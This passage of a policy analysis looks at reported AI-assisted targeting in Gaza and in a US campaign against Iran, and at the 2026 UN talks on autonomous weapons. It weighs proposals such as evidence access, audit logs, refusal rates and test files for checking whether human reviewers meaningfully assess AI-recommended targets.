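Governments also said little about Gaza in the weapons talks. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia, Britain, Austria and China respond to the expert group's report, but none mentions Gaza or recommendation systems. The agenda gave them little reason to, because the talks were limited to autonomous weapons.

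### What states agreed in September and November

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) credits the report with defining the weapons and affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But after states including Russia and the United States insisted on late changes, the group cut references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons, as well as the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

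The most useful ideas to carry over to recommendation systems would have been explainability, meaning that a reviewer can see why software marked someone, and traceability, meaning that others can later reconstruct what the reviewer did. The officers' accounts leave doubt about whether reviewers could see the software's reasons, and the public argument over the 20 seconds persists because outsiders can't reconstruct the reviews.

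The final phrase may also be weaker. Human Rights Watch had urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The chair and Turkey's delegate both spoke of "control and human judgment", so a state could argue that only the judgment has to be human. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey added that these references create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control.

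By then 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, about 55 per cent of its membership, but a majority isn't enough under a consensus rule. Before the review conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal talks on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries favour binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names the same three countries as the main obstacle.

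The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. ABC Color writes that the parties agreed to open formal negotiations, while Khaama Press writes that they failed to do so, but both say a binding result is not guaranteed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

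Even the result the ICRC wanted would not have covered Lavender, because the mandate concerns autonomous weapon systems. Three days later the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council in broader terms. According to the title of her statement (ICRC, 2026), no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. A recommendation system is a technology, so this principle would cover it, but no draft rule yet follows from the principle.

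### Company limits and American targeting

The same gap appeared in a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the American AI company that makes Claude. The dispute began over a contract in February 2026 and became a public fight about who sets the limits on military AI. Shoker and Dorsey argue that the "red lines" AI companies promote set a very low standard. They say the companies' focus on extreme cases, such as fully autonomous weapons, draws attention away from the tools they are already helping to build, which select and prioritise targets for people to approve.

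According to Human Rights Watch, American forces reportedly relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that incorporated Claude, to identify priority targets in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. Shoker and Dorsey count more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That rate is somewhat lower than the 430 a day that Israel attacked early in the Gaza war, but it would put similar pressure on anyone who had to check targets' identities. How long American officers spent on each target is not public.

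Lavender, as the officers describe it, would not have violated a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Such a ban still has value, since it keeps someone in the process who can refuse. But a company that wanted to exclude the reported practice would have to set conditions on how its customer reviews recommendations, and would need a way to check whether the customer followed them.

Shoker and Dorsey also think the companies' safety tests are poorly suited to this use. Most of the tests measure a model in static conditions, without tired officers, superiors or a queue of targets. The US military has also been losing people who might test models for this use. Its centre for protecting civilians shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025.

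### What reviewers would need

Campaigners and scholars have proposed several conditions that a government could set for officers who approve AI-generated targets. The officers' accounts suggest that some of these would be easy to meet on paper.

The most basic requirement is access to the evidence behind a score. Writing for Perry World House, Zena Assaad and Dorsey argue that models whose reasoning nobody can question are ill-suited to military decisions, and that designers should require explanations from the start. The reported procedure would probably have satisfied a rule that the evidence be available to officers, but not a rule that they read it.

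An army could technically comply by showing the features that raised the rating. In the invented case of Karim, who took over his brother Yusuf's phone, the screen might list 14 calls to known Hamas members. The list would be accurate and would explain the rating, but Yusuf had made the calls. A stricter rule would require the officer, before approving a target, to name two pieces of evidence apart from the rating: one that the man belongs to the armed group, and another that he is the person now using the phone.

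Reviewers also need enough time. Human Rights Watch lists time, training, information and procedures as necessary for exercising judgment. Twenty seconds would fall short of any sensible minimum for reading a file. But a single minimum for every case would be crude, because the experiments with photographs showed that some comparisons take only seconds. It would also be easy to evade. If the software blocks approval for ten minutes, an officer can open the file and do something else until the time is up. It would be better to measure how long reviewers take to find known errors and to staff the work accordingly.

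Assaad and Dorsey want people to keep the authority to question or override recommendations, particularly when time is short, and the reported procedure does surprisingly well here. B. could reject a woman's name, and none of the officers describes a punishment for dropping a target. But superiors were shouting for more targets, and an army can formally keep the right to refuse while praising the officers who approve the most.

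Refusal rates would show whether the right to refuse means anything in practice. If B. checked 50 names a day and one in ten was wrong, he would have seen about 100 wrong names over 20 working days. If an officer in that position had refused only the targets who were women, his commander would have known that the right to refuse had very little effect.

A government might address overly fast approvals directly by limiting the rate at which an officer could make them, just as the expert group's draft would limit how many attacks an autonomous weapon may carry out by itself. No source reports a cap on approvals in Gaza, where the reported pressure was to propose more names.

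A cap would prevent overload, but it would not make officers use the time it allowed. If it allowed ten minutes per name in a ten-hour day, the limit would be 60 names. If B. handled 50, he would have stayed within that limit while checking each name for 20 seconds. The cap would also have to count people rather than decisions, because otherwise the officer who put about 1,200 people into the tracking system in one day could have recorded a single decision.

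### What others would need to check the reviewers

An investigator would first need logs. Assaad and Dorsey call for systems that others can audit at every stage, from finding a target to assessing the strike afterwards. Nobody outside the military can say whether Lavender would have passed such an audit, because it is unknown whether the system recorded what officers opened.

The weakest form of compliance is to record the officer, the name and the time of approval, but not what he read. An army might also ask for reasons but let officers enter a standard sentence or have a language model write one. The file would then look better than B.'s, although nobody had thought harder about the man targeted. Keeping full logs but showing them only to the unit that made the decisions would be no better.

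A more demanding idea is to measure how well reviewers perform. Shoker and Dorsey would evaluate the model together with the data, interface, people, command structure and pace of work around it. One way to test reviewers is to mix files with known answers into their ordinary queue, a method airport security already uses for baggage screeners.

An inspector could test officers by inserting 20 files containing errors of the kinds they described, such as a shared name or a phone that has changed hands. If two of the 20 involve a woman's voice, an officer who checks only the speaker's sex will find only those two. Twenty files are enough to tell him apart from a careful reader, because a reviewer who usually catches one error in ten would find ten of the 20 by luck less than once in 100,000 attempts. The inspector would also need to add correct files, or an officer could get a perfect score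 by rejecting every file.

The reported procedure would have failed this test, because the military measured how often Lavender was right, not how often officers noticed its errors. An army that wanted an easy pass could insert only women's files as the errors, and officers who checked only whether a target was male would catch all of them. Somebody outside the targeting unit therefore has to choose the errors. With that safeguard, this proposal is the hardest of those made to satisfy with paperwork alone.

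The reported procedure comes closest to meeting the substance of the requirement for testing before use, because the military did check a sample of Lavender's output by hand. But it did so during the war, while analysts were still checking the output for mistakes. The military later dropped those checks, and no source reports a test of the procedure without them.

Assaad and Dorsey describe a similar shift in Project Maven, the predecessor of the Maven Smart System. Its users gradually turned it from a video analysis tool into a targeting tool. Assaad and Dorsey argue that such a change should trigger a new legal review. Lavender reportedly underwent the same kind of change, from an auxiliary tool to a source of names that were adopted automatically, although no source mentions any change to its code.

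An army can also easily comply formally with a testing requirement. It can test a system once on a list made with a high threshold, then quote the result after lowering the threshold. It can also test on records from another war, though Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another.

### Policy, speed and doubtful facts

Some experts think AI is the wrong thing to blame. The former GCHQ director David Omand blamed any failures on the rules people set. Assaad and Dorsey accept that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass a formal legal review of new weapons, but they think the problem lies in how the military used the systems.

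This is largely right. Commanders could have ordered a 20-second check for names that came from an informer, and no software decided that 15 civilians could be killed in a strike on a junior operative. But an informer can't supply 37,000 names, and a permissive policy does more damage when it can be applied to more people.

The objection is therefore a better reason to reword the rule than to reject it. A rule could apply whenever an officer approves a person as a target, whatever the source of the name. That would also avoid an argument over whether Lavender is an AI system or a database. Human Rights Watch's moratorium is more vulnerable to this problem because it applies only to AI. An army could deny that its software is AI, and the moratorium would not cover a careless list that people had compiled by hand.

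Armies will object that they don't have time for stricter review. They buy these systems for speed. Human Rights Watch describes ASGARD, a British project that the army tried out in Estonia in 2025 and presented as cutting the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. Slowing down does have a drawback, because a militant may leave before the review ends.

Human Rights Watch replies that an army shouldn't create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. This argument is persuasive for a planned strike on a home, but much less so for soldiers under fire. A sensible rule would let commanders shorten the review when delay puts people in immediate danger. It would also require them to record the reason, because otherwise they would soon treat every case as urgent.

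Software might also speed up the review. The US Department of Defense says that tools including an AI assistant called AskSage cut the time taken to validate information about civilians and their surroundings by 97 per cent in an army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the claim, and Shoker and Dorsey point out that saving time doesn't ensure the answer is right. If the claim holds up, though, armies have to give up less speed for care than they suggest.

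A more difficult objection is that the facts are disputed. It would be unwise to derive a minimum review time from B.'s account, for instance by concluding that ten minutes must be safe because 20 seconds was not.

Most of the proposals don't depend on whether he was right. Logs and test files would add some paperwork, but they would show whether the military's analysts examined every target independently. If the analysts didn't, these records would have exposed the problem within weeks. Armies have good reasons not to publish their methods, but they could show the records to an inspector with a security clearance, which would benefit a government that is sure of its procedures more than it would benefit its critics.

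### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said states should choose the form of human control themselves. He added that such weapons could considerably reduce the harm of war. Turkey's position, that the agreed text creates no new standard, has much the same effect.

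They have a point about the basic duty. The law of targeting and the military's own directives already required a fuller check where one was feasible. Adding a sentence that told officers to use their judgment would have changed little in October 2023.

Leaving the form of control to each state is harder to defend. Israel chose its own form, an independent examination by an analyst, and three years later outsiders still can't establish whether analysts carried it out. Austria warned at the same meeting that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. The deleted traceability requirement would have addressed part of this problem for autonomous weapon systems. Even if the expert group restores it by 2028, an officer in B.'s position would not have to record what he checked unless states also extended the requirement to recommendation systems.
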